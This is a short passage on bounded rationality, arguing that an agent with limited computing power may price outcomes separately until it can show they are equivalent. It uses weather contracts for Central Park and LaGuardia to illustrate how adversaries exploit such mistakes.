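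An agent can also become easier to exploit if, in trying to be consistent, it mistakenly treats different outcomes as equivalent. For example, an agent that has seen Central Park and LaGuardia report similar temperatures might give contracts on the two weather stations the same price. An adversary with a better forecast for each station could then sell it whichever contract was less likely to pay.

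An agent short of computing power has a reason to value two descriptions separately until it has good evidence that they are equivalent. It gains most from checking descriptions that it uses often, because merging those saves the most effort. Adversaries are also most likely to examine these descriptions, so saving effort and avoiding exploitation mostly give the agent reason to fix the same inconsistencies. Neither gives it much reason to check a pair that it rarely uses and that others would struggle to recognize as equivalent.
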